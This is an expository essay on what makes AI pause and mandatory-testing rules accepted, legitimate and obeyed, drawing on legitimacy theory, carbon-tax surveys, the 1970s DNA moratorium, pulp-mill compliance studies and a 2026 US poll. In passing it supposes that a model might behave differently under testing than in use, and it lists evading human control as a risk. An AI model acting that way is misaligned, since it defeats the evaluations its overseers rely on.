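# Public and industry acceptance of pause and mandatory testing rules for frontier AI

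## Acceptance, legitimacy and compliance: the terms and the three reasons

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, translate a contract and explain a medical result, whereas other systems are built for one job, such as recognising faces. A small number of companies build frontier models, and some of those companies and some researchers think the models could do serious harm. Campaigners and legislators have therefore proposed special rules for them, mainly a pause in development and mandatory testing before release. Companies would have to obey these rules, and the public would live with the results. Either group may support a rule, tolerate it or oppose it, and their reasons affect how long the rule lasts once it becomes a burden.

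A pause is a halt to developing or training AI systems above some level, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. The best-known proposal for one is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published in March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Most of the cost would have fallen on the companies that were ready to train such a system, because they would have kept paying staff and renting computers while their planned product earned nothing. A company still behind GPT-4 stood to lose much less, and might even have gained, since it could keep working below the limit and catch up. Customers would have lost out too, but they would hardly have felt it because they would have been waiting for something they had never used.

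Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its release. Testers might check whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, or whether it can break into a computer network. California's SB 1047, a bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have required developers of the most expensive models to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or enable mass casualties or damage on a similar scale. The developer pays for the evaluators, and a bad result can delay the launch. Part of the cost is fixed, so it burdens small developers more than large ones unless the law exempts them.

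### Supporting, believing, obeying

People tend to confuse acceptance, compliance and legitimacy because a popular and respected rule is usually also obeyed. Acceptance is stated support for a rule, or willingness to live under it. Compliance is doing what the rule requires, whatever the motive. Legitimacy is the belief among those affected that a rule or rule-maker is appropriate and ought to be followed.

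Legitimacy is easy to misread because the word has two meanings. Philosophers also use it for their own judgment that a government has the right to rule, while social scientists mostly mean a belief that other people hold. The social-science tradition goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, whom Mazepus (2016), in *What makes authorities legitimate in the eyes of citizens?*, quotes as tracing "every kind of willingness to obey" to a belief. The political scientist Ian Hurd argues in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999) that an outsider can't tell whether a rule is just from the fact that some actor considers it legitimate. Nor can an outsider tell from this whether the rule is wise.

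Acceptance, legitimacy and compliance can each occur alone. A developer may comply with a testing law that it considers silly, and that it thinks the legislature had no right to pass, because the fine would cost more than the tests. Compliance can even be accidental, since a company with no plan to train a larger model obeys a pause by carrying on as before. Acceptance occurs alone when a driver tells a pollster that the speed limit should be lower but exceeds the current one on the way home, or when a company endorses a pause but keeps training. A company may also back a national law that it considers badly made because it expects something worse from the states.

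A company can consider a rule legitimate without supporting it or complying with it. Suppose a small developer believes that the legislature has every right to demand tests and that companies ought to obey once it has done so. The developer still opposes this particular law and would rather leave the market than bear its cost. In the meantime, it fails to comply because nobody on its staff knows how to run the tests. Hurd points out that beliefs about legitimacy can also cause disobedience directly, since they may lead people to break a law that conflicts with them.

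The weaker sense of acceptance, willingness to live under a rule, is closest to legitimacy, and the two are easy to confuse in a survey. They differ because people can put up with a rule for years without thinking it legitimate, resigned to it because they see no way to change it.

Hurd notes that belief in a rule's legitimacy may come from the rule's substance, or from the procedure or source that produced it. Someone can trust a testing agency and dislike one of its tests. Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Legitimacy*, reviewed 1,299 publications and sorted organisations into four states: accepted, proper, debated and illegitimate. By "accepted" they mean that nobody has recently considered whether the organisation is legitimate, which is narrower than support. Shoppers, for example, do not weigh up the legitimacy of each item of food they buy. "Proper" describes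 an organisation that someone has recently examined and approved, which Deephouse and colleagues regard as less secure than being taken for granted. Rules for frontier AI are too new to be accepted out of habit, so most of them belong among the debated cases, where people look for reasons.

### Three reasons and where they come from

Three such reasons cover much of what people say for or against an AI rule.

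Correctness is the judgement that the facts warrant the rule and that the rule will achieve its purpose. A person can believe one without the other. For example, they may be sure that frontier models are dangerous but doubt that testing will help, perhaps because a model might behave differently in a test than in use.

Fairness is the judgement that the rule was made properly, applies evenly and shares its burdens justly. Even people who think the danger is real may object that a pause is unfair if it binds private laboratories but exempts a military one.

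Self-interest is the judgement that the rule benefits or spares the person or firm judging it.

The three reasons are combined from several typologies of legitimacy and obedience. None of the main typologies contains exactly these three, though each contains most of them.

The most cited typology of legitimacy comes from organisational sociology. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) divides it into pragmatic, moral and cognitive forms. The paper defines legitimacy as a general perception that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" within some socially constructed system of norms and beliefs. Deephouse and Suchman later advised dropping "desirable" because it blurs the distinction between legitimacy and status or reputation.

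Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. Suchman describes three kinds: exchange legitimacy comes from what the audience gets out of a policy, influence legitimacy from the audience's part in making policy, and dispositional legitimacy from a sense that the organisation has good character and means its audience well. A company grants a testing agency exchange legitimacy if it likes the agency because the agency's certificate helps it sell to banks. If the agency let the company help write the test manual, the company may grant it influence legitimacy as well.

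Moral legitimacy asks whether something is right, and in particular whether it promotes the welfare of society, rather than whether it benefits the person judging. Suchman lists four subtypes:

- Consequential legitimacy comes from results. A testing agency earns it by catching dangerous models.
- Procedural legitimacy comes from sound methods, and matters most where results are hard to see. If no catastrophe follows a release, nobody can tell whether the tests prevented one, so the agency has to show that it tested carefully.
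- Structural legitimacy comes from being the right kind of body for the job, with the staff, laboratories and legal standing that people expect of a tester.
- Personal legitimacy comes from the standing of individual leaders, and tends to leave when they do.

Cognitive legitimacy involves no approval at all. A thing has it when people find it comprehensible or cannot easily imagine the alternative.

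Consequential legitimacy is close to correctness, and procedural legitimacy is close to fairness. The fit is imperfect because Suchman was classifying evaluations of organisations rather than rules, and because a careful test method suggests both that a rule will work and that it treats developers properly.

Hurd instead begins by asking why states follow so much international law when no world government enforces it. He gives three general reasons an actor might obey a rule: it fears punishment (coercion), it believes obeying serves its own interest (self-interest), or it believes the rule is legitimate and ought to be obeyed (legitimacy). He treats these as ideal types that seldom occur in pure form.

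Coercion and self-interest share an arithmetic. In either case an actor who is neutral about risk breaks a rule when

*B* > *p* × *F*

where *B* is the gain from breaking it, *p* the chance of punishment and *F* the size of the punishment. Suppose, with invented figures, that skipping a test is worth $40 million to a developer and the fine is $100 million. If the regulator catches one offender in four, the expected fine is $25 million and the developer skips the test. At one in two the expected fine is $50 million and the developer runs it. What distinguishes coercion, for Hurd, is that it leaves the actor worse off than before the threat, whereas self-interest leaves the actor better off than on any other path open to it. His model of coercion concerns physical force, so a fine for a missed safety test falls somewhat awkwardly between his two categories. It counts as coercion on the ordinary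 definition, obedience from fear of punishment or force.

Legitimacy works differently because the actor has internalised the rule. By internalisation, Hurd means that an outside standard becomes part of how the actor understands its own interests, so that it obeys out of habit and needs a special decision to break the rule. Such a company does not repeat the calculation above each quarter. The chapter *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?* covers a related topic in the terms of psychology, where an extrinsic motive is one unrelated to the action itself. How to treat fairness, legitimacy and morality is an open question there too.

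Political scientists also divide legitimacy by stage. Fritz Scharpf separated input legitimacy, which depends on whether citizens had a say, from output legitimacy, which depends on whether the policy solves their problems. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between is open, competent and accountable. For a testing law, the input is the vote and the consultation, the throughput is how evaluators choose their tests and hear appeals, and the output is fewer dangerous releases. *The public legitimacy of artificial intelligence governance* (Lünich and Starke, 2026) applies this scheme to AI and lists fairness, performance and distributive outcomes among the factors that shape perceptions of legitimacy. It leaves for further research how people move from output towards input criteria as AI becomes a political issue. Among the three reasons, such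 a move would shift weight from correctness to fairness.

Two other schemes are closer to the three reasons. Levi (2019) attributes people's belief in a government to the delivery of promised goods and services, procedural justice, and, because those two are not always enough, justifications based on widely shared moral principles. The management scholar Leigh Plunkett Tost, whose model Deephouse and colleagues summarise, distinguishes instrumental, relational and moral evaluations. Relational evaluations concern how an organisation affects a person's identity and sense of worth.

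| Scheme | Nearest to correctness | Nearest to fairness | Nearest to self-interest | Outside the triad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suchman | Consequential | Procedural, partly structural | Pragmatic | Cognitive, personal |
| Hurd | Legitimacy from a rule's substance | Legitimacy from its procedure or source | Self-interest | Coercion |
| Scharpf and Schmidt | Output | Input, throughput | Output, when the judge is the one who gains | |
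| Levi | Shared justifications, in part | Procedural justice | Delivery of goods and services | |
| Tost | Moral, in part | Relational, moral in part | Instrumental | |

The three reasons don't cover every case, as the last column shows. A company may comply out of fear, and a citizen may go along with a rule without thinking about it.

Fairness may matter even when a rule works well. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses the history of social media to argue that good performance does not guarantee that people will recognise authority as rightful. The platforms gave people far more access and reach than older media had, but the public still came to question why a few firms should set the terms of speech. Meta, the owner of Facebook, created an Oversight Board to review its decisions on content. In Abiri's account, the board could make moderation look less arbitrary but could not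 explain why Meta should hold the power. Abiri argues by analogy and does not measure anyone's view of a testing law. Still, the analogy suggests that tests developers run on themselves could be technically excellent and leave people asking who put the developers in charge. Tom Tyler's studies of why people obey the law suggest the same about ordinary legal authorities.

Fairness also needs to be separated from self-interest, because people often call a rule "unfair" when they mean it is expensive for them. *Perceived Legitimacy of Social Scoring Systems* (Loefflad and Chen, 2023), a study of systems that rate people's conduct, distinguishes whether people find the procedure just, whether they find their own score favourable, and whether they consider the system legitimate.

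### Is self-interest a kind of legitimacy?

Suchman makes self-interest the basis of one of his three forms of legitimacy, while Hurd treats it as an alternative to legitimacy. The disagreement is odd because Hurd quotes Suchman's definition with approval. He likes that it covers both an individual's sense that something is appropriate and the community the standard comes from.

Suchman and Hurd differ partly because they wanted to explain different things. Suchman asked how organisations keep the support of the people they depend on, and for that purpose a supporter who stays for the benefits still counts. Hurd asked why an actor obeys a rule and what it will do when circumstances change. A self-interested actor, in his sense, constantly recalculates, values the rule only for its payoff, and abandons it when something better turns up. If that attitude counts as legitimacy, we can no longer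 use legitimacy to predict what actors will do when the payoff goes.

A large AI company that already employs many evaluators might lobby for a law that requires every developer to test. If the tests cost each developer $20 million a year, they would take 0.2 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion, but 20 per cent from a rival that earns $100 million.

On Suchman's account, the law has pragmatic legitimacy with this company, specifically the exchange kind. On Hurd's account, the company's support is not yet evidence about legitimacy. Both descriptions fit the same press release, but they differ once the law changes. Suppose the legislature has the state pay for small developers' tests, at no expense to the large company. The large company would lose its competitive advantage, while the safety benefit would remain. If the company supported the law for that advantage, its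 enthusiasm should cool. If it thought the law was correct, it has no reason to change its mind, and if it cared about sharing burdens fairly, it should like the new version better.

Critics of such a company often conclude, from the fact that the law hurts its rivals, that this is why the company backs it. This does not follow, because a rule can be both correct and profitable for the firm that supports it. As long as both are true, someone who believes both will behave exactly like someone who believes only one. Hurd notes that self-interest can always be offered as an explanation, and that this is no reason to make it the default. The company's own account of its motives is no better as a default.

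Deephouse and colleagues offer a way to narrow the dispute. They separate the definition of legitimacy from the criteria people use to judge it, and they require that a judgement generalise into a broader view that the organisation is appropriate in its society. On that reading, the judgement that "this law is good for us" may be the start of a belief in legitimacy, but it is not yet legitimacy. They also caution that the types of legitimacy are analytic concepts that cannot be fully separated in practice.

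Hurd's narrower usage seems better for AI rules, because the practical worry is whether corporate support will last. Legitimacy then means the belief that a rule ought to be followed. Correctness and fairness are two grounds for that belief, and self-interest is a separate reason for going along. But we should not also adopt his strict picture of the self-interested actor. Hurd distinguishes having interests from being self-interested, since an actor can pursue its advantage within a set of rules that it takes for granted. Many companies probably do this. They will lobby hard over who has to test, but it may never occur to them to ignore the law once it passes. Such a company supports or opposes the rule out of self-interest and obeys it because it regards the law as binding, so no single motive explains its behavior.

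### Telling the reasons apart

Outsiders cannot directly observe a company's motives for complying, and the people who run it may not know them. Hurd considers five kinds of evidence. The first is the rate of compliance, which he thinks cannot distinguish between motives because they all produce the same act. The second is the reasons actors give for complying. These are more informative, though leaders may choose reasons that make them look like good citizens or hard-headed bargainers. The third is the excuses actors make when they break a rule. A developer that skips a required test and then argues at length that the law did not cover its model is treating the law as something it must answer to, or at least thinks its audience does. The fourth is whether other powerful bodies defend an institution when it is under threat.

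The fifth method, which Hurd uses himself, is elimination. He works out what the world would look like if each motive were the main one and compares that with the facts. Canada could not defend its border against an American invasion, yet the border is stable, so fear does not explain its stability. Foreign ministries do not regularly reconsider whether to respect their neighbours' sovereignty, so calculation does not explain it either, which leaves legitimacy. By the same reasoning, if nearly every AI developer tests even though the regulator has few inspectors and small fines, fear is an unlikely cause. Hurd concedes that none of the five methods gives a compelling answer, and elimination is weakest where someone has overlooked a possible explanation, such as habit.

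Better evidence of why people support a testing law comes from seeing how their support responds when one thing changes. If it shifts with new findings about what models can do, or with a discovery that the tests miss the dangers they were meant to catch, that suggests people are judging the law's correctness. If it shifts when a different body issues the same rule, or after a proper hearing, they are judging its fairness. Responses to exemptions can help separate fairness from self-interest. A company that complains about a rival's exemption may be motivated by either, but self-interest is a less likely motive for a company that turns down its own exemption, because it has given something up.

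The most natural way to test whether support for a rule rests on self-interest is to see whether it lasts when the rule leaves the supporter worse off. If it does, it must have another basis. Members of the public can be asked whether they would still want a pause if it delayed a useful product by a year, or mandatory testing if it made a subscription more expensive. Without such questions, their support for a rule that binds somebody else shows little about which of the three reasons is behind it. For companies, the disadvantage can be a delayed launch or a lost contract.

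Hurd calls it inconsistent to say that legitimacy shows its power when an actor obeys against its own interests, because an actor that has internalised a rule has changed its view of what its interests are. The objection is fair, but the test still works if an outsider can measure what the company gives up, such as revenue or months. The harder problem is that a company may accept a loss this quarter to build a reputation that it expects to profit from later, in which case its compliance doesn't show that it sees the rule as legitimate.

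How a developer behaves when no one is watching helps show whether it complies because of coercion. Where people comply out of fear, Hurd expects heavy spending on surveillance and low compliance when the enforcer is not looking. So a developer that runs the full set of tests on a model it uses only internally, when no inspector would have known if it had skipped them, is probably not acting from fear.

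How a company responds when its rivals stop complying is also evidence of why it complied. If it keeps complying at a competitive disadvantage, simple self-interest looks like a poor explanation. If it stops, the reason is less clear. It may have stopped because compliance had become a competitive handicap, or because it thinks a rule that only some obey is unfair. A company that complied because it thought the rule correct might also stop, depending on the rule. Much of the benefit of a pause depends on others stopping too, and a company that halts alone may simply hand the lead to whoever carries on. Even a sincere believer in a pause might start training again once its rivals had, so resuming is weak evidence of why the company paused. With testing, the danger a company is looking for is in its own model, so a company that believes in testing has much the same reason to test whatever its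 rivals do. Dropping safety tests because a competitor has dropped them is therefore much harder to reconcile with ever having thought them necessary.

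## Why people and firms accepted earlier rules

Surveys about climate policy have measured correctness, fairness and self-interest in the same people and about the same rule. Much of this work concerns carbon taxes, which charge for fuels according to the carbon dioxide they release. Like a testing law, a carbon tax imposes a cost today to prevent a harm later, and voters cannot easily tell from experience whether it is working.

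A pooled analysis of 51 articles, with 119,465 participants in 33 countries, compared fifteen possible influences on support for climate taxes and laws. Perceived fairness and effectiveness were the most important. Knowledge about climate change was only weakly related to support, as were self-enhancement values, roughly the weight a person puts on their own wealth and status. Demographic variables had little or no relationship with support. The weak result for self-enhancement values does not rule out self-interest as an influence, since someone who cares little about wealth may still oppose a tax that they expect to hurt them.

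### Which beliefs go with support

Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Climate Change*, asked about self-interest more directly. Between March 2021 and March 2022 they surveyed 40,680 people online in 20 countries about three policies: a carbon tax that returns the money in cash transfers, a ban on combustion-engine cars, and a public green infrastructure programme. For each policy, they asked respondents whether it would reduce emissions, which groups would win or lose, whether their own household would lose, and whether they supported it. The samples in middle-income countries overrepresent educated city dwellers, so the survey may overstate support there.

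Beliefs like these overlap, because someone who thinks a tax will fail may also expect to lose by it. To divide the credit, the researchers used a method that adds the beliefs to a regression one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes:

share of belief *j* = average over all orders of [*R*² just after adding *j* − *R*² just before]

Here *R*² is the fraction of the variation in support that the beliefs added so far account for. As an invented example, suppose belief in effectiveness accounts for 30 per cent of the variation on its own, expected personal loss for 20 per cent, and the two together for 40 per cent. Effectiveness adds 30 percentage points if it is added first and 20 if it is added second, so its share is the average of the two, 25 per cent. The share for personal loss is the remaining 15 per cent.

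With the real data, the largest shares and a few of the smaller ones were as follows.

| Belief | Share of variation in support (%) | Nearest reason |
|---|---|---|
| My household would lose | 14.5 | Self-interest |
| The policies would reduce emissions | 14.0 | Correctness |
| The policies would reduce pollution | 10.1 | Correctness |
| Low earners would lose | 8.3 | Fairness |
| The policies would help the economy | 4.4 | Correctness, perhaps self-interest |
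| Climate change worries me | 4.2 | Correctness |
| I will suffer from climate change | 4.0 | Self-interest |
| I trust the government | 1.6 | Fairness, loosely |

The strongest single predictor, by half a percentage point, is the expectation that one's own household would lose. But the two beliefs about effectiveness together account for 24 per cent, well ahead of any other reason, though part of that lead may come from asking about effectiveness twice. The beliefs and personal characteristics such as income, education and car use together account for about 70 per cent of the variation. The characteristics alone account for only 17 per cent, so what people think a policy will do predicts their view of it much better than their personal characteristics do.

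Fairness in this table covers only who loses money, not who made the policy or how. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also asked directly whether each policy was fair, and the answers had a correlation of 0.89 with support. That is equivalent to 79 per cent of the variation (0.89 squared), far more than for any belief in the table. Such a high figure suggests that many respondents used "fair" to mean much the same as "I'm in favour". The same habit could have lifted perceived fairness to the top of the pooled analysis, so its ranking there may be weaker evidence than it looks.

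Worry about climate change was a weak predictor of people's views on climate policy, at least partly because most people were worried. In every country surveyed, about three-quarters of respondents or more called climate change an important problem, and such a common belief can explain little of the disagreement about policy. Worry could matter more where people still disagree about whether a danger exists.

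Support for a policy depended a good deal on its design. In high-income countries, 37 per cent backed a carbon tax if the revenue funded equal transfers to everyone, 54 per cent if it went to the poorest households, and 63 per cent if it went to environmental infrastructure. In several EU countries, people also preferred a ban on combustion-engine cars to a penalty of €10,000 or €100,000 for buying one. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues suspect that a penalty seems unfair because the rich can afford to pay it, whereas a ban applies to everyone.

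### What happened when researchers changed the beliefs

None of this shows whether people's beliefs about a policy cause their support for it or the other way around. People who dislike a tax may convince themselves that it won't work. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues checked for this in an extra survey of 1,000 Americans that rewarded accurate answers about the policies. The link between beliefs and support stayed about as strong. This makes it less likely that people misreported their beliefs, but they may still have sincerely adopted beliefs that fit their politics.

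The main test was an experiment within the survey. Before the policy questions, a random group of respondents watched a two-to-three-minute video on the damage climate change would do in their country. A second group watched a five-minute video on how the three policies work and whom they affect, including drawbacks such as the higher price of electric cars. A third group watched both videos, and a control group watched neither.

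The policy video significantly raised support for the carbon tax in every country except Mexico. Support rose by an average of 27 per cent relative to the control group, ranging from 11 per cent in China to 55 per cent in Germany. From a base of 37 per cent, the average rise would be about ten percentage points. The share of people who thought low earners would gain from the tax rose from 30 to 47 per cent. The video on climate damage made people more worried and more willing to sign a petition or give away part of a prize, but it barely changed their support for the policies.

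So explaining how the rule works increased support for it more than warning about the danger did. The viewers were probably not just trying to please the researchers, because the policy video had no clear effect on support for compulsory home insulation, a policy it didn't cover.

It is harder to tell which reasons changed people's support, because the same five-minute video changed beliefs about effectiveness, about poorer households and about the viewer's own finances. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues used the correlations they had already found to check whether these changes in belief could account for the size of the change in support. The predicted change was close to the actual one for the car ban and the infrastructure programme. The match was weaker for the carbon tax, so people may have had some other concern about it that the survey missed. A cleaner experiment would change only one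 belief, which is difficult because any honest account of a tax covers both what it does and who pays.

Explaining a policy can also fail to win support for it. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues describe work by Matto Mildenberger and others in Canada and Switzerland, where governments were already paying households rebates under their climate policies. People in both countries underestimated the rebate, but telling them the true amount had a very small effect in Switzerland and reduced support in Canada, especially among Conservative voters. Mildenberger's team concluded that party identity mostly shapes attitudes to the carbon tax. Information may come too late once a policy has become a partisan issue, though evidence from two countries is limited.

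### Fair procedure and everyday obedience

The climate surveys hardly cover procedural fairness, meaning how fairly officials make and apply a rule. The best-known evidence on it comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), which draws on telephone interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and second interviews with 804 of them a year later. Tyler asked how often they broke six everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting, and what they thought of the police and the courts.

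Residents who saw the authorities as legitimate reported breaking the law less often, even after Tyler allowed for how likely they thought they were to be caught. That perceived risk was a weak predictor, while a person's own view of whether the offence was wrong was a stronger predictor than legitimacy. When Tyler looked at where legitimacy came from, he found that people who had dealt with the police or a court judged them more by whether officials had listened, treated people evenly and been polite than by who won. If that is right, a developer could lose an argument over a testing rule and still accept the rule, provided it was given a proper hearing.

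But Tyler did not assign anyone to fair or unfair treatment. People with a law-abiding temperament may break fewer laws and also think better of the police, and people who are often in trouble may get rougher treatment because of it. The second round of interviews helps because it let Tyler account for what people had thought a year earlier, but it cannot rule out a cause he did not measure. He also relied only on people's own reports of how often they broke the law.

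In a 2017 review, the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep found little evidence that changing how officials treat people changes how far those people obey the law. Even the effect on attitudes is unsettled. In a randomised trial in Queensland, drivers thought better of the police after breath tests in which officers followed a script written to be fair. In a Scottish trial modelled on it, drivers stopped this way were less satisfied than those stopped in the usual way.

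### A research pause that scientists kept

In July 1974, eleven biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment in their own field, recombinant DNA. This work involved joining genetic material from different organisms and growing it in bacteria. The letter, written for a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, covered experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would put DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria.

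The request had no legal force, yet researchers are generally thought to have complied for the seven months or so that it lasted. Several things made this easier. The moratorium covered a small part of the field, so most laboratories could work on something else. The people who called for it were leaders in the research and committed to it first. In the same letter, they proposed a way to end it by asking for an international meeting and a committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. A biologist who broke the moratorium would also have gained little, since the point of a forbidden experiment was to publish it, and publishing would have revealed the violation. Belief in the danger, a fair division of the burden and concern for one's career all favored compliance, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

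At the meeting, held in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, scientists replaced the halt with graded precautions. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more containment it needed, both from the laboratory's design and from weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. NIH turned this scheme into guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its funding.

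Compliance with the guidelines was a little less consistent. In 1977 a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to isolate the gene for rat insulin, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified.

Companies that took no NIH money had no legal duty to follow the guidelines, but they generally did. In 1977 Congress was considering several bills that would have put every laboratory under binding rules. A company that already followed the guidelines could argue that no such law was necessary, and it would be in a better position in court if something went wrong. Genentech, founded in 1976, also avoided some of the burden by making its first human proteins from chemically synthesised genes, which were less restricted than genes taken from human cells. This behaviour looks like self-interest, although a company that thought the precautions sensible would have acted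 in much the same way.

The people who lived near the laboratories had played no part in any of this. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, gained a role in 1976, when Harvard University planned a new containment laboratory there. The city council imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments, and the city appointed a review board of eight residents, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA. The board heard from scientists on both sides for months. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and the council soon passed an ordinance adopting that recommendation.

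The Cambridge ordinance applied to every laboratory in the city, so the guidelines bound private companies there as well. The decision also came from a board outside the profession. Many scientists had feared that lay people would ban the work, but they got roughly the rules they already had. Under Tyler's account, the hearing would explain the peace that followed. Alternatively, the evidence may have convinced residents that the precautions were good enough, which is a judgement about whether the rules were correct. The ordinance did not keep business out, and Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

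### Why pulp mills polluted less than the law allowed

The biotechnology companies followed rules that didn't bind them. Similarly, pulp mills, which make the raw material for paper, have polluted far less than their permits allow. *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2003) covers 14 mills with comparable technology in British Columbia, Washington State, Georgia, Australia and New Zealand. The researchers collected discharge records for 1998 and 1999 and conducted about 70 interviews with managers, regulators and activists. The mills were not a random sample, because the researchers chose some for their good or middling reputations and badly run firms could refuse to take part.

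At nine mills in the United States and Canada where discharges could be compared with the legal limit, organic pollution, measured by the oxygen it uses up in the water, averaged 38 per cent of the limit, and suspended solids averaged 36 per cent. A company that cared only about fines would have little reason to cut its discharges so far below the limit.

Tougher enforcement did not produce cleaner mills either. American regulators were known for strict rules and large penalties, and managers at a company with mills on both sides of the border complained of an "enforcement frenzy" in the United States. Yet the American mills were as likely to be in the dirtier half of the sample as in the cleaner half.

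Part of the gap between discharges and limits is a margin of safety. Equipment breaks down, so a mill that aims for the exact limit will sometimes exceed it. Mills that keep this margin are still acting out of fear of the law. *Social License and Environment Protection*, an earlier working paper on the same mills (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2002), compares this to driving five miles an hour below the speed limit on a well-policed road.

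Some firms also spend money on things that no permit covers, which a margin of safety cannot explain. One mill that used to receive 300 to 350 complaints a year about its smell spent $13 million on odour control that the law did not require. A manager explained that "the driver is to pacify the community." Gunningham and colleagues say that companies need this kind of acceptance, which they call a social licence. Neighbours and campaigners cannot issue permits, but they can cause problems for a company in other ways. In New Zealand the law let residents challenge changes to a mill's permit, and one mill faced 169 submissions. Greenpeace hung a banner from the headquarters of an American company. The company then hired environmental staff and cut its discharges over the next few years.

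In many cases, firms went beyond the law out of long-term self-interest. Managers mostly described doing so as good business. One called it risk management, and others spoke of building up goodwill they could draw on after a spill. A good reputation could also bring easier treatment from officials. Kagan and colleagues compare two mills in the same American state that both had to plan for cutting dioxin, a toxic by-product of bleaching with chlorine. The mill with good relations with officials had 18 months to produce an engineering report. The other had to submit a preliminary report within six months, a work plan within eight and the engineering report within ten.

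Still, mills under similar pressure did not all react alike. One in New Zealand answered a Greenpeace campaign with court injunctions and publicity of its own, and it had the worst record in the sample for organic pollution and suspended solids. Before analysing the pollution figures, Kagan and colleagues therefore scored each mill's management style from its managers' attitudes and actions, on a scale from "environmental laggard" to "true believer". Average organic pollution fell steadily along the scale, from 4,726 kilograms a day at the one "reluctant complier" to 1,288 at the "true believers". The correlation between style and organic pollution was 0.76. For the other two pollutants, the paper gives two slightly different sets of correlations, all between 0.55 and 0.66.

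This is the study's best evidence that conviction matters, but the correlation of 0.76 comes from only twelve mills, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. Money may also explain both the conviction and the good records, because companies that were more profitable in the early 1990s tended to have more ambitious managers at the end of the decade. But two mills that struggled financially throughout the 1990s were classed as "true believers" and had good or excellent records.

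Conviction and pressure from neighbours also reduced pollution less than the law had. Kagan and colleagues attribute the largest cuts to expensive equipment that mills installed because a regulation required it or was about to. They think companies accepted the cost partly because a regulation carries an implicit promise that every competitor will have to pay too. That promise appeals to both fairness and self-interest.

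One Canadian mill spent $1 billion on new facilities and gave up chlorine altogether in the early 1990s. The paper made from its pulp was cream-coloured and cost more, so demand was limited. The mill lost money and went back to using some chlorine, though it remained one of the cleanest in the sample. Managers at other mills regarded the switch as an experiment not to repeat.

Social pressure also depends on the industry. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009), a later study of trucking by the same researchers, is a reason not to generalise from the pulp industry.

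### Where the comparison with frontier AI breaks down

The United States alone had 244 pulp mills in the late 1990s, so a regulator could compare them with one another and no single mill could hold up a rule. The few companies that build frontier AI are easier to watch and should find it easier to agree among themselves. But each has more bargaining power, and a pause or testing agreement loses a large part of its coverage if even one company drops out.

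The commercial stakes are different as well. When the recombinant DNA moratorium began, there was almost no industry to resist it. Genentech was founded more than a year after Asilomar. Scientists who waited lost some months and perhaps the credit for a discovery, whereas an AI developer that waits may lose investors, staff and customers. The insulin race in San Francisco suggests, on a small scale, that competition can weaken compliance with a rule that researchers had largely written for themselves.

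Frontier developers also have few neighbours like those of a pulp mill, who can notice a bad smell or foam in the bay without an expert's help. A dangerous capability in a model may be invisible until someone tests for it and publishes the result, so public pressure on developers depends much more on disclosure.

International rivalry was less of an obstacle in the earlier cases than it might be to an AI pause. Pulp mills sold into a world market, and foreign competition limited how much any mill would spend, but no government saw paper bleaching as a matter of national security. Biologists outside the United States also joined the moratorium, and Soviet scientists came to Asilomar. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret programme that went on to use genetic engineering for biological weapons. It is not known whether anyone in the programme broke the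 moratorium. The other scientists had no way to check, and their own restraint had not depended on being able to.

The carbon-tax results are also hard to apply to mandatory AI testing. Motorists can roughly work out what higher petrol prices would cost them, and expecting to lose money was the strongest single predictor of their views on the tax. Developers pay for mandatory testing, so someone answering a poll about it has no obvious household loss to weigh.

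## Mandatory testing in US polls

US pollsters have asked about mandatory AI testing many times since 2024, and large majorities have favoured it almost every time. But the size of the majority depends a good deal on the other options offered, and few of the questions help explain why people answer as they do.

A June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute shows how much support for a policy depends on the alternative offered, because it compared the same policies in different pairs. The institute is a US nonprofit that, according to TIME, advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development. It questioned 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June. It recruited them from opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys, and weighted the answers to match population figures for gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote.

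### One ban, two levels of support

The full wording is in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). Three of the questions asked "Which approach to AI regulation would you prefer?" and offered two of these three policies:

- No regulation. AI systems "would not be subject to regulatory requirements", users would bear all the responsibility for illegal activity, and the producers of models would face no additional rules.
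- Regulatory guardrails, which the institute also calls mandatory standards. Companies "would be mandated to implement safety measures and security standards" for their most advanced models. The models would need guardrails against extreme risks, such as helping someone make a bioweapon or evading human control.
- A ban. Building systems more powerful than today's "would be made illegal for the time being", until more research had proved them safe.

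A separate question asked whether government review of advanced models before release should be required or voluntary.

| Choice offered | First option (%) | Second option (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78 | 8 | 14 |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66 | 21 | 13 |
| A ban or no regulation | 63 | 17 | 19 |
| Required review or voluntary review | 65 | 22 | 14 |

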